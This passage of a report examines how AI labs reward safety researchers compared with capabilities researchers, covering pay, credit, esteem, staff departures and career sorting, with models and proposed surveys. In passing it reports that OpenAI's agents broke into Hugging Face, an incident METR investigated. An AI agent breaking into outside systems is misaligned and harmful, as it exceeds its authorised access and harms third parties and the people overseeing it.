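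If this is right, public credit adds to the incentive that Holmstrom's theory predicts, which is to write original papers rather than build dull but useful monitoring systems.

### Making credits comparable

Scientific journals have a partial solution in CRediT (Contributor Roles Taxonomy), a standard list of 14 roles that includes conceptualization, software, data curation, investigation, validation and supervision. Authors choose the roles they performed, and some journals also ask whether each person led the work, shared it equally or supported it.

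The two imaginary promotion candidates from earlier were an engineer who made each training step 8% faster and a tester who found that a model broke into computers. Under CRediT, the engineer would be listed as the lead for software and the tester as the lead for investigation, so their credits would take the same form. But in the o1 list, the engineer might be a "core contributor", while the tester would be just one of 17 names under a function.

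CRediT has no role for safety, however. A person who measures a model's ability to write code would also get credit for investigation, so an outsider still couldn't compare safety staff with capabilities staff. A lab would have to record the area of work alongside the role and degree of contribution, for example "cyber safety, investigation, lead". Anyone could then count how many people led work in each area and check whether safety staff led as often as their colleagues, which would be a far better measure than the position of a heading.

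The company would still decide who led, and managers could favor friends or use the word "lead" to reward people they couldn't promote. Collecting accurate roles from 3,000 people for every release would also be tedious, though a lab could update a single record as people finish projects. Poaching is a harder problem, because a list showing who led reinforcement learning for a successful model would be extremely useful to a competitor's recruiters. If a lab published one voluntarily, its rivals would have no obligation to do the same.

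## Who is admired inside the labs

Colleagues can see who does good work without a contributor list, so a researcher with no public credit can still be highly regarded inside the company. Almost all the evidence about internal reputation is testimony. Some of it describes safety staff as overlooked or unwelcome, especially at OpenAI in 2024 and xAI in 2026. But a few safety researchers have become prominent enough to criticize the industry in public while still working in it.

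### Builders and people who urge caution

In 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected video testimony from current and former AI lab employees for its frominside.ai project. The participants, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said that labs celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. Reuters reported this in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The story attributes the claim to the employees as a group and doesn't tie it to a particular person or lab.

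The participants Reuters quotes by name talk mostly about danger. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment research engineer at OpenAI, described the labs as racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, came closer to discussing standing. She said that before she left in 2024, the company was becoming more siloed and it was getting harder to shape the technology's direction. This describes a loss of influence, but people can lose influence and still be respected by their colleagues.

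People who agree to appear in a safety nonprofit's videos are probably more worried than their colleagues, but current employees have something to lose by taking part, which makes their criticism more credible. A bigger problem is that "builders" and "people who urge caution" aren't the same groups as capabilities and safety staff. A safeguards engineer who finishes a misuse classifier in time for a launch is a builder, while Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, worked on pretraining. A lab could admire its safety engineers and still dislike anyone, on any team, who wants it to slow down.

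### The computing power OpenAI promised

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, gave the best-known account of safety work's low standing at a lab when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. But he told the remaining staff that he was counting on them to change the culture, so he apparently didn't think the problem lay only with executives.

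Leike complained that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about six people familiar with the team, it never received close to that amount. OpenAI's researchers could also request extra chips between quarterly budgets, but leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Neither the company nor the two executives the sources linked to the refusals responded to Kahn.

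The promise was vague. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so under the last interpretation the company had not yet fallen behind. The refused requests are better evidence because they don't depend on what the promise meant.

Leaders can respect a team's research and still refuse it more chips. The team had about 25 people at a company of roughly 1,000, so 20% of the computing power would have given each member about eight times the company average. But OpenAI had chosen that figure itself and had presented the work as critical. Kahn's sources gave no figures on how often OpenAI refused similar requests from capabilities teams, and without them one can't show that the team had unusually low standing.

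Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. Within safety work, they favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on how to make future models safe. If their answer reflected their real views, testers might gain standing at OpenAI while researchers working on problems that could take ten years lost it.

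Office politics may also have played a part. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that Leike and three others known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed, although Leike called on the board to resign. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted for the dismissal. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting computing power grew worse afterward, but another said it had been there from the start. If the majority are right, some colleagues and executives may have resented the team more for disloyalty than for its work on safety.

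The shortage of public complaints before mid-2024 is weak evidence that safety staff were content, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

### OpenAI's safety researchers in 2026

More recent testimony about OpenAI includes praise from Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, the three safety researchers it dismissed in the autumn of 2026. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that until then they could disagree openly and that the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organizations. They called this "part of what made OpenAI special". They had little reason to flatter a company that had just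 fired them, although the contrast with its earlier culture also strengthened their case against the dismissals.

OpenAI's research leaders described the past in similar terms in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*: "We championed their voices, supported their work, and placed enormous trust in them". The company had also given at least one of the three an important job. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak describes himself as OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

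The two sides disagree about whether that esteem still exists. Wang warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI denies this. Colleagues may become more careful about what they say even if they don't know which account is true, and safety researchers who do so may become less visible.

### A "dead org" at xAI

In February 2026 a former xAI employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at the company. Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* relays the remark and a second former employee's claim that Elon Musk was trying to make the company's model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. If that claim is accurate, xAI's owner disapproved of its safety staff's aims, which was a worse problem for them than being overlooked.

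Musk responded that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency site. A company can sensibly make every engineer responsible for safety without a safety department, but it would then need to welcome concerns from any engineer. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that xAI didn't. His lawsuit claims that the company dismissed him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leaders about safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

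Safety work at xAI seems to have had little esteem despite its senior leadership. A cofounder, Jimmy Ba, was in charge of it until that February, but at least one former employee still considered the work dead.

### Prominent safety researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that wants talented people to work on AI risk, introduced him on its podcast as "the legendary Neel Nanda". That praise comes from outside the lab, and a colleague who trains Gemini might not share it. But Nanda evidently felt secure enough while working at Google DeepMind to take part in the frominside.ai project and say there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction.

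Nanda thinks his own specialty is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, according to a summary of his interview with Rob Wiblin. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts, attracted a lot of attention but did not meet the field's early expectations. Simple probes, which are small classifiers trained on the same activity, worked surprisingly well. So safety researchers can apparently admire an ingenious method before anyone knows whether it is useful.

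Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly echoed Coxon's warning. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). Curi reports that several other people still at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's concerns. This suggests that Anthropic tolerates open disagreement from safety leaders, but it is only indirect evidence of admiration, because a company preparing to list its shares might also tolerate criticism to avoid a public fight.

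Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) draws on conversations with dozens of people at AI companies over several months and reports that they were increasingly alarmed. But people can share a safety researcher's fears without respecting the researcher's work. A pretraining engineer might believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still think the alignment team is making no progress.

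### How builders could gain more esteem

On launch day, customers try the model, benchmark scores appear and the whole company sees what the builders have achieved. A safeguards engineer whose system blocks an attack six weeks later gets no comparable public attention. If launches are the main cause of any difference in esteem, safety staff whose work makes a launch possible should have higher standing than those who study future models, and capabilities researchers whose experiments never reach a product should have low standing. No one seems to have tested either prediction at a lab.

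How people meet may matter just as much. Suppose a tester reviews 20 product features, approves 18 in writing and asks for a meeting about the other two. Everyone who meets the tester will do so over a problem, even though the tester approved most of the features. The resistance that Ali and colleagues found among product managers could easily outlast the dispute that caused it.

Computing power affects esteem in two ways. Chips that one team uses are unavailable to another, so researchers can infer from the allocation what their leaders value. The allocation also determines what a team can achieve. Superalignment published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. A team with modest results then has a weaker case for more chips. Safety work that needs few chips,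 such as training a small probe, would largely avoid this problem.

### Where influential researchers get their leverage

Researchers with safety concerns can persuade executives. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge their leaders and influence company policy. Brockman abandoned plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with lawmakers instead of resisting regulation, and the company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. The researchers were probably not the only influence, since Curi's sources say executives were also responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents.

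Curi attributes the group's leverage to scarcity, since labs need highly specialized researchers to extend what the technology can do and very few people are good enough. On this account, researchers gain power through capabilities work, or through skills that capabilities teams want, and can then use it on behalf of safety. Wiblin similarly argues that companies give in to objections because they fear their staff will see them as "the bad guys" and leave. That fear gives safety causes a lot of influence even if nobody admires the safety team.

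Sutskever's career fits this explanation. He was a cofounder and chief scientist of OpenAI whose reputation came largely from making models more capable. Kahn's sources said that when he stopped working there, the superalignment team lost the only member with enough political capital to secure its share of computing power. Leike, a longtime alignment researcher on the same team with the same mission, could not replace him. The comparison is imperfect because Sutskever's part in Altman's dismissal may itself have damaged the team. And if the team was short of computing power from the beginning, as one source said, even Sutskever's standing had not been enough to fix that.

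The dismissals of Wang, Balesni and Korbak are harder to interpret. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes an observer who called the three researchers central to several of OpenAI's biggest recent safety developments, including the METR investigation and an effort to agree on a standard for monitoring models across labs. The case shows that prominence in safety has limits as a source of power, but it doesn't show that prominence in capabilities lacks such limits, because OpenAI might also have dismissed a star pretraining researcher for the breach of trust it alleges.

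Wider support for caution could also give safety staff more standing. More than 1,000 lab employees have backed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which asks the US government to pace AI development. Wang put the number at 1,386 including herself, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier-lab employees, which implies a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. Neither count separates safety staff from capabilities staff, so it is unclear whether the petition shows that many pretraining and product engineers share the safety teams' concerns or mainly that the safety teams agree with each other.

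Safety expertise probably gives people influence over technical questions, such as how to test a model. For larger decisions, the scarcity of a person's skills seems to better explain why executives listen to them. An alignment researcher who could also lead a major training run would have both sources of influence.

### Are some safety posts ceremonial?

Some critics of the labs argue that their safety jobs are close to ceremonial. They say safety staff can't keep up with the pace at which companies scale their models, and mainly reassure the public and attract idealistic recruits. Defenders reply that worried people inside the labs are useful because they can see what is happening and report recklessness. Capabilities researchers may also take the risks more seriously if they regularly eat lunch with someone who does.

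The defenders' points are reasonable, but they only show that a job without power can be worth taking. A stricter test is whether the company would make the same decisions if the post were empty. Superalignment did real research, but by that test it had little influence over its own computing budget. If the former xAI employees are right, any safety posts left there in early 2026 were probably ceremonial or nearly so.

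Other safety posts at OpenAI are more than ceremonial. Korbak's work with METR helped outsiders investigate an embarrassing incident at his own company. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model more powerful than the one it had just released, and the Wall Street Journal reported that this followed internal safety tests. The testers' findings apparently changed a major commercial decision, even if executives made the final choice.

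Low esteem is also poor evidence that a post is ceremonial. Colleagues have little reason to resent a tester who can't delay anything, so some resentment may be a sign of real power. A famous safety researcher who gives talks but has no say over releases would have a much more ceremonial role.

### What a staff survey would have to ask

Outsiders can survey lab employees, as the AI Whistleblower Initiative has done to learn what stops people from reporting wrongdoing (The Cognitive Revolution, *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*). A survey about esteem would need different questions and should start without telling respondents that it is about safety.

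Each respondent could name five people outside their own team whose work they most admire. Suppose safety staff make up 10% of a lab's technical staff but receive only 60 of the 2,000 nominations made by 400 capabilities researchers. That is 3%, less than a third of the share expected if everyone were equally likely to be named. But people nominate colleagues they know. If safety staff are only 4% of the people these researchers regularly work with, most of the gap comes from lack of contact rather than lack of respect.

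Further questions could separate esteem from pay, rank and power:

| Question | What the answers would help to settle |
|---|---|
| If two jobs had the same pay and level, one in safety and one in capabilities, which would you advise an ambitious friend to take? | Whether safety has lower standing once pay and rank are equal |
| How much do you respect the safety team's work, and how much do you think your colleagues do? | Whether people privately respect safety staff but wrongly assume that others don't |
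| When did a safety recommendation last change a release, a training run or a budget, and what changed? | Whether a post is ceremonial |
| How many of your team's requests for extra computing power did leaders approve in the past year? | Whether safety teams get refusals more often than others |

The survey should ask the question about recommendations of both safety staff and the people they advised, since each group may exaggerate its own importance. It would also need to sample employees at random and include people who left during the past year. Otherwise the results could depend on whether the most dissatisfied employees had already resigned. An independent organization would have to keep the answers confidential, because in a team of four even a job title can identify the person who complained.

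## Whether ambitious researchers sort toward capabilities

Differences in pay, rank, credit and esteem could affect who chooses which job at a lab. Economists call it sorting when people with different abilities and motives end up in different jobs. If ambitious researchers sort toward capabilities, then among equally able people, those who care more about advancement should choose capabilities work more often. The comparison has to hold ability constant because a lab that gave its best-paid jobs to its strongest candidates could seem to attract the most ambitious ones. The published evidence consists of headcounts, surveys, alumni reports and individual accounts, and none of it measures ambition, ability and job choice in the same people.

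### A model of the choice

Suppose a researcher has two offers, one in safety and one in capabilities. The capabilities offer is better by $300,000 a year, which includes the difference in pay and whatever the researcher would give up for faster promotion and more esteem. But the researcher also wants to reduce the risks of AI. The strength of that motive, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and at its maximum it is worth $400,000 a year. Ambition, a, is the weight the researcher gives to the reward gap. The researcher chooses safety when

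θ × $400,000 > a × $300,000

If a is 1, a researcher chooses safety only if θ is above 0.75, so 25% of such researchers do. If a is 0.5, θ only has to be above 0.375, so 62.5% choose safety. These numbers are illustrative.

| Reward gap | Share choosing safety if a = 1 | Share choosing safety if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 25% | 62.5% |
| $200,000 | 50% | 75% |
| $38,000 | About 90% | About 95% |

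Cutting the gap to $200,000 affects the more ambitious group twice as much as the less ambitious one. If the groups are the same size, the cut also raises the ambitious share of the safety staff from 29% to 40%. The gap in the last row is roughly the difference between the average midpoints of OpenAI's advertised salary ranges for safety and capabilities jobs. A gap that small would cause almost no sorting, so any strong sorting at OpenAI would have to come from equity, rank or esteem.

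In the model, ambition and concern about safety are unrelated, which may be wrong. Someone who wants to make a mark on the world might be especially drawn to the problem they consider most important. If θ runs from 0.5 to 1 for ambitious researchers and from 0 to 0.5 for the rest, then with the $300,000 gap, 50% of the ambitious group and 25% of the others would choose safety. An observer would conclude that ambition leads people to safety, even though every ambitious researcher would have chosen it without the gap. So a simple comparison of how ambitious safety and capabilities staff are can't show how the rewards affect researchers' choices.

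### What biologists gave up to do science

There is good evidence from biology that researchers will accept less money for work they prefer. Stern (2004), as described in Williams's *Scientific workforce* (2015), surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical center and looking for a long-term job. He collected 164 job offers made to 66 people who had each received more than one. For every offer he recorded the salary, whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their own projects.

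When Stern compared offers across different people, jobs with more scientific freedom paid slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. When he compared offers made to the same person, jobs with more freedom paid about 17% less (an estimate of −0.19 in log salary). The result held when he left out academic jobs.

Differences in ability explain why the answer changed. Suppose a very able biologist can earn $120,000 in a job that doesn't allow publishing or $96,000 in one that does, and a less able biologist can earn $80,000 or $64,000. If the first takes the publishing job and the second doesn't, the publishing job pays $16,000 more, even though either biologist would give up 20% of their pay to publish. Comparing average pay in a lab's safety and capabilities teams could mislead in the same way, in either direction. A better test would compare the safety and capabilities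 offers made to the same person.

In Stern's model, a job that allows science pays a person of ability γ more than one that doesn't by

γ × (φβ − α)

where β is what the employer gains from the science, φ is the share of that gain the researcher can bargain for, and α is how much the researcher values doing science. The difference is negative, as Stern found, when α is larger than φβ. Applied to labs, this would mean that safety researchers accept lower pay if they value the work highly, but that the discount shrinks or reverses where safety work earns the company money. A reward-model scientist would then give up less than someone studying problems that may arise in ten years.

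The biologists may still have been ambitious, however. Williams points out that the study doesn't rule out career motives, since publications show future employers how good a scientist is. Some of the 66 may have accepted a lower salary to improve their later job prospects. An ambitious AI researcher could take a safety job for the same reason, because safety teams publish more freely. Stern's results therefore show that job content can make up for some lost salary, but not that people who accept the lower salary care less about advancement. The results also come from a small sample of biologists and concern freedom to publish rather than a chance to prevent harm.

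### How many people work on safety

In early 2026 Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Of these, 119 were at Anthropic. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm used a broad definition that included bug-bounty participants, who look for flaws in return for rewards, and safety fellows on temporary contracts.

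OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but declined to give their own figures. Anthropic said its key teams all include people who work on safety. The objection is plausible, because a search of public profiles can easily miss a "member of technical staff" whose profile doesn't mention safety.

The 11,000 also include salespeople, lawyers and office managers, so 3.4% isn't the share of researchers who work on safety. If half of all employees were technical, the share would be about 7%, and if Glass.ai had also missed half of the safety staff, it would be about 14%. Counting papers instead wouldn't help much because, as a commenter under *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* observes, frontier labs rarely share research that improves their best models.

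Even an exact headcount couldn't test the sorting claim, because the model assumes every researcher has offers for both safety and capabilities work, while real labs limit the number of posts. A lab that opens 100 safety posts will have at most 100 safety staff, even if 1,000 good researchers wanted the jobs.

### People who trained for safety

MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, publishes data on what its alumni do next. Fellows chose safety before they joined, so the data measure how many stay with it, not how many ambitious newcomers prefer it to capabilities.

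*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of the 72 alumni from the first four programs who answered its survey worked on alignment or control, as employees, interns or independent researchers. Only one of the 72 reported working on capabilities, though MATS also listed two others who replied later. Of these three, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another combined alignment and pretraining there, and the third was at a startup incubator working on companies meant to improve AI safety. Two of the three apparently saw some safety purpose in jobs that the survey counted as capabilities.

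The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, so about 85 didn't reply. Alumni who had left safety had less reason to answer. If one in five of the nonrespondents had moved into capabilities, the true share would be about 11% instead of 1%. That would still be a small minority, but it would matter if it included the most capable people.

Among MATS scholars who stayed on for an extension of the spring 2024 program, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, 30 said the fellowship had strengthened their résumé and 21 said it had got them a reference from a mentor, though MATS warns that the sample is heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni. Safety training evidently helps some people advance, so an ambitious student doesn't have to avoid it.

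Applications have risen sharply. Transformer reported a roughly twentyfold increase over three years and an admission rate nearly as competitive as Harvard's. The completed applications in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* show a smaller and less steady rise:

| Cohort | Applications | Change from the cohort before |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 1,184 | Not shown |
| Seventh | 878 | −26% |
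| Eighth | 1,454 | +66% |
| Ninth | 1,296 | −11% |
| Tenth (summer 2026) | 2,210 | +71% |

A twentyfold rise to 2,210 would mean a starting point of about 110. That is possible if applications grew very quickly before the sixth cohort, but Transformer may have counted differently. About 120 people, or one applicant in 18, received offers for the tenth cohort.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that rewards for capabilities work have left safety short of interested newcomers. They are weaker evidence about experienced researchers, who are most likely to receive generous offers from capabilities teams. The share of MATS applicants with doctorates rose from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth, then fell to 8% in the tenth. The fall may not be real, since the education categories for the tenth cohort add up to only 75%. Interest in capabilities jobs probably also grew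 over the period, and without comparable figures for those jobs, one can't tell whether interest in safety grew faster or slower.

### Choosing an employer instead of a role

People who worry about AI can choose to work for a lab they trust. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted some top engineers. Besides Jan Leike, the magazine named two former Google researchers who had joined the company, Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby. A reputation for safety can also help a lab recruit for capabilities work, because a pretraining engineer who joins Anthropic for its values still makes its models more capable.

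Movement between labs is weak evidence of how researchers sort between safety and capabilities work, partly because it depends on contracts. Google DeepMind reportedly held some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to 12 months, which would have reduced departures to rivals regardless of what the researchers wanted.

Labs have also hired experts who used to study them from outside. Celia Ford, writing in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, lists several who moved in 2026. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left academic jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin joined Google DeepMind, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, became OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

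Money could explain many such moves. Median salaries for American professors in philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000. According to Ford, an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. But she thinks access to the companies may be even more tempting. Ball argued that decisions made inside these companies, out of public view, will matter more to the future of AI than most people realize.

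Safety researchers have a similar reason to join a lab. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. Some lab employees say they have little more access than academics do, so newcomers may overestimate this advantage.

These people first chose whether to work inside or outside a lab, before choosing between safety and capabilities. The difference in pay is often larger for the first choice. Transformer notes that the average computer science doctoral student receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Ambition may therefore draw more safety researchers away from universities and nonprofits than from the labs' safety teams. Such departures weaken independent research, and Ford expects that some subjects will be off limits to the experts who have joined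 labs.

### Approval is not a career choice

A survey by Grace and colleagues for the research organization AI Impacts reached 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that 72% said the field should give more priority to safety research. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024, before the incidents of 2026.

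A person can want more safety research without wanting to do it. The respondents were also mostly academics with no company affiliation, so few were deciding between two teams at a lab. In the model, a researcher with a θ of 0.6 might well belong to the 72% but would still choose capabilities if a were 1 and the gap were $300,000.

The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, published data from Interviewing.io, an interview coaching service. More of the service's clients were preparing for interviews at Anthropic than at any other company, with Google at 17% and OpenAI at 16%. They were paying for the coaching, so their interest was more than passing. But the figures don't distinguish applicants who want to build safeguards from those who want to speed up training.

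A better survey would ask researchers to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs that differ in field, salary, rank and freedom to publish. Suppose a person prefers capabilities at $500,000 to safety at $400,000, but prefers safety once its salary reaches $450,000. That person values working on safety rather than capabilities at between $50,000 and $100,000 a year. If the survey also measured ambition, it could show whether ambitious people place a lower dollar value on working in safety or care more about rank. Their answers might still differ from what they would do with real offers.

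### Too few safety posts

A shortage of safety jobs could lead safety-minded people to take capabilities work even if rewards were equal. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reported that extremely selective hiring keeps promising candidates out of AI safety and that AI automation is raising the bar further. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, an informal count of 69 openings at safety organizations, found that only 11 named a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. The share of early-career posts was nearly identical on Anthropic's job board.

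Research roles of any kind are a small share of the labs' job openings. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that they made up 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's in March 2026, while sales and related roles made up more than a quarter at both. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on custom chips were 3% of its total, so it probably had about 50 for research, only some of them in safety. A single advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, so these figures are a rough guide to the number of jobs.

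For newcomers, the shortage of openings seems a better explanation than ambition, since one in 18 applicants got a place at MATS and many jobs ask for years of experience. If so, raising the pay of junior safety staff would attract more applicants without making the teams any larger. It might still improve the teams by giving employers stronger applicants to choose from.

### Different skills

Some people go into capabilities because they are good at it. Agarwal and Ohyama (2012) treated scientists' choice between industry and universities as depending on ability, preferences, and how each employer combines basic and applied science. A lab's need for particular skills could similarly lead researchers with the same ambitions into either safety or capabilities.

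The skills overlap too much for this to be the whole explanation. For research posts that involve experiments, MATS bases half of an applicant's score on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. Technical execution covers machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics, all of which a pretraining team would value.

Relevant experience does count, however. MATS multiplies the research-skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, 0.85 if it is in a neighboring area and 0.6 if it is distant. An applicant who earned 90 out of 100 on every part would score 90 overall with directly relevant experience and 72 with distant experience. A strong capabilities researcher who wanted to switch could lose a place to someone weaker who had specialized earlier. Small differences early in a career, such as which professor had room for another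 student, might then last for years and have little to do with ambition.

### The belief that capabilities work helps

Other researchers choose capabilities because they expect to do good there. 80,000 Hours gave several versions of this argument in its 2023 career review of working at a leading AI lab. A lab job builds skills and connections that a person can later bring to safety work. Some research that makes models more useful may also make them safer. And a respected employee can influence a lab's culture, since criticism carries more weight from a high performer.

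80,000 Hours judged that broadly advancing capabilities was probably harmful. It told readers to avoid jobs such as making large training runs more efficient unless they felt very good about the lab's effect on the world. It also asked 22 informed people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that advance capabilities, and the 11 who answered disagreed with one another.

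Even a weak form of this belief can have a large effect in the model. Suppose researchers think a capabilities job at a lab they trust would satisfy a quarter of their safety motive. Choosing safety then adds at most $300,000 of satisfaction instead of $400,000. With a $300,000 reward gap, the share choosing safety falls from 25% to zero among researchers with an a of 1, and from 62.5% to 50% among those with an a of 0.5.

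Belief and ambition are hard to separate because an ambitious person has a reason to believe that capabilities work helps with safety. Some experts cited by 80,000 Hours warn that people can change their minds to match their surroundings without hearing a good argument. So a survey of current capabilities staff would probably overstate how many joined to help with safety. Researchers would have to ask people their reasons before they received an offer, and again a year or two into the job.

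### Worried people who leave

A lab can also lose its most concerned staff after hiring them. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in the autumn of 2026 because his team at Google DeepMind was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought progress was already too quick. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic's pretraining work for similar reasons. If 20 of 100 capabilities researchers are very worried and 10 of them leave, the worried share falls from 20% to about 11%. Someone who surveyed the remaining 90 might think that worried people had avoided capabilities work from the start.

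Safety teams also lose people this way. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and was the lead writer of the unsigned GPT-6 Astra system card before he resigned that autumn. He said he was "joining a parade of former colleagues". Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, quit in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although Alexander reports that this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

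These cases rest on the leavers' own accounts, and nobody can work out from them how often such departures happen. They do show that some people put their views on safety ahead of very large sums of money. The effect on sorting depends on which teams lose more of these people. Departures like O'Callahan's make capabilities teams less concerned about risk, and safety teams lose experienced leaders when people like Sharma go.

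### Data that would separate the explanations

The labs already hold much of the necessary data in their recruitment and personnel records. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Prediction | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards attract ambitious people to capabilities | Among people with both kinds of offer, the more ambitious choose capabilities more often, especially when the reward gap is wide | Offers and acceptances, with ambition measured before the offers |
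| Too few safety posts | Many capabilities staff first applied for safety jobs and failed to get one | Each person's earlier applications |
| Different skills | Ambition makes no difference among people who qualify for both jobs | Interview scores for both kinds of work |
| Belief that capabilities work helps | Capabilities staff expected to reduce risk before they joined | Surveys before and after hiring |
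| Departure of worried staff | New recruits to capabilities are more worried than those who have stayed for years | Surveys of each year's recruits, with records of who left |

Outsiders could use job advertisements to start checking whether the labs are short of safety posts or safety applicants. Epoch AI, a research organization, keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's advertisements. If safety advertisements usually disappear within days while capabilities ones stay up for months, the shortage is probably of safety posts. Some companies leave an advertisement up permanently to collect names, so the archive would be much more informative alongside the number of applications.

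Anthropic could also study what happened after it sharply raised its advertised pay for reinforcement learning in the spring of 2026. If rewards sort people, the share of recruits with both kinds of offer who chose reinforcement learning should have risen afterward, and more alignment researchers should have asked to transfer. OpenAI's pay ranges stayed closer together, so it could serve as a comparison. The increase should also have affected ambitious people more than others, which would help distinguish sorting from a general preference for higher pay.

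The incidents of 2026 could provide a similar test. The tenth MATS cohort ran that summer, so its applicants almost certainly applied before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and the break-in can't explain the record number of applications. It would be better to compare the tenth cohort with the first one whose applications opened after July.

The direction of any effect on the labs is hard to predict. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that scandals make companies afraid of losing staff and recruits. A frightening incident might persuade a capabilities engineer to transfer to safety, or to leave the industry as O'Callahan did. It might also lead a lab to open more safety posts, which would increase the number of safety staff even if nobody's preferences had changed. To distinguish a change in preferences from a change in openings, a lab would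 have to count transfer requests separately from approved transfers, and applications separately from hires.

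## The standing of safety engineers in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power

No AI lab appears to have opened its personnel files to outsiders, but at organizations that build aircraft, spacecraft and reactors, accident investigators and regulators have read engineers' emails, interviewed employees and traced who paid for safety work. Most of these inquiries followed an accident, so they are better evidence of how safety jobs lose their standing than of how often this happens.

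An engineer who checks other people's designs needs independence, authority and prestige, and organizations often provide one without the others. Independence means that the engineer's budget, pay and promotion don't depend on the project under review. Authority is the power to refuse a design or a launch without first persuading the project's manager. Prestige is the respect of other engineers, which affects whether they listen to a warning and whether talented people want the job.

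### NASA before the Columbia accident

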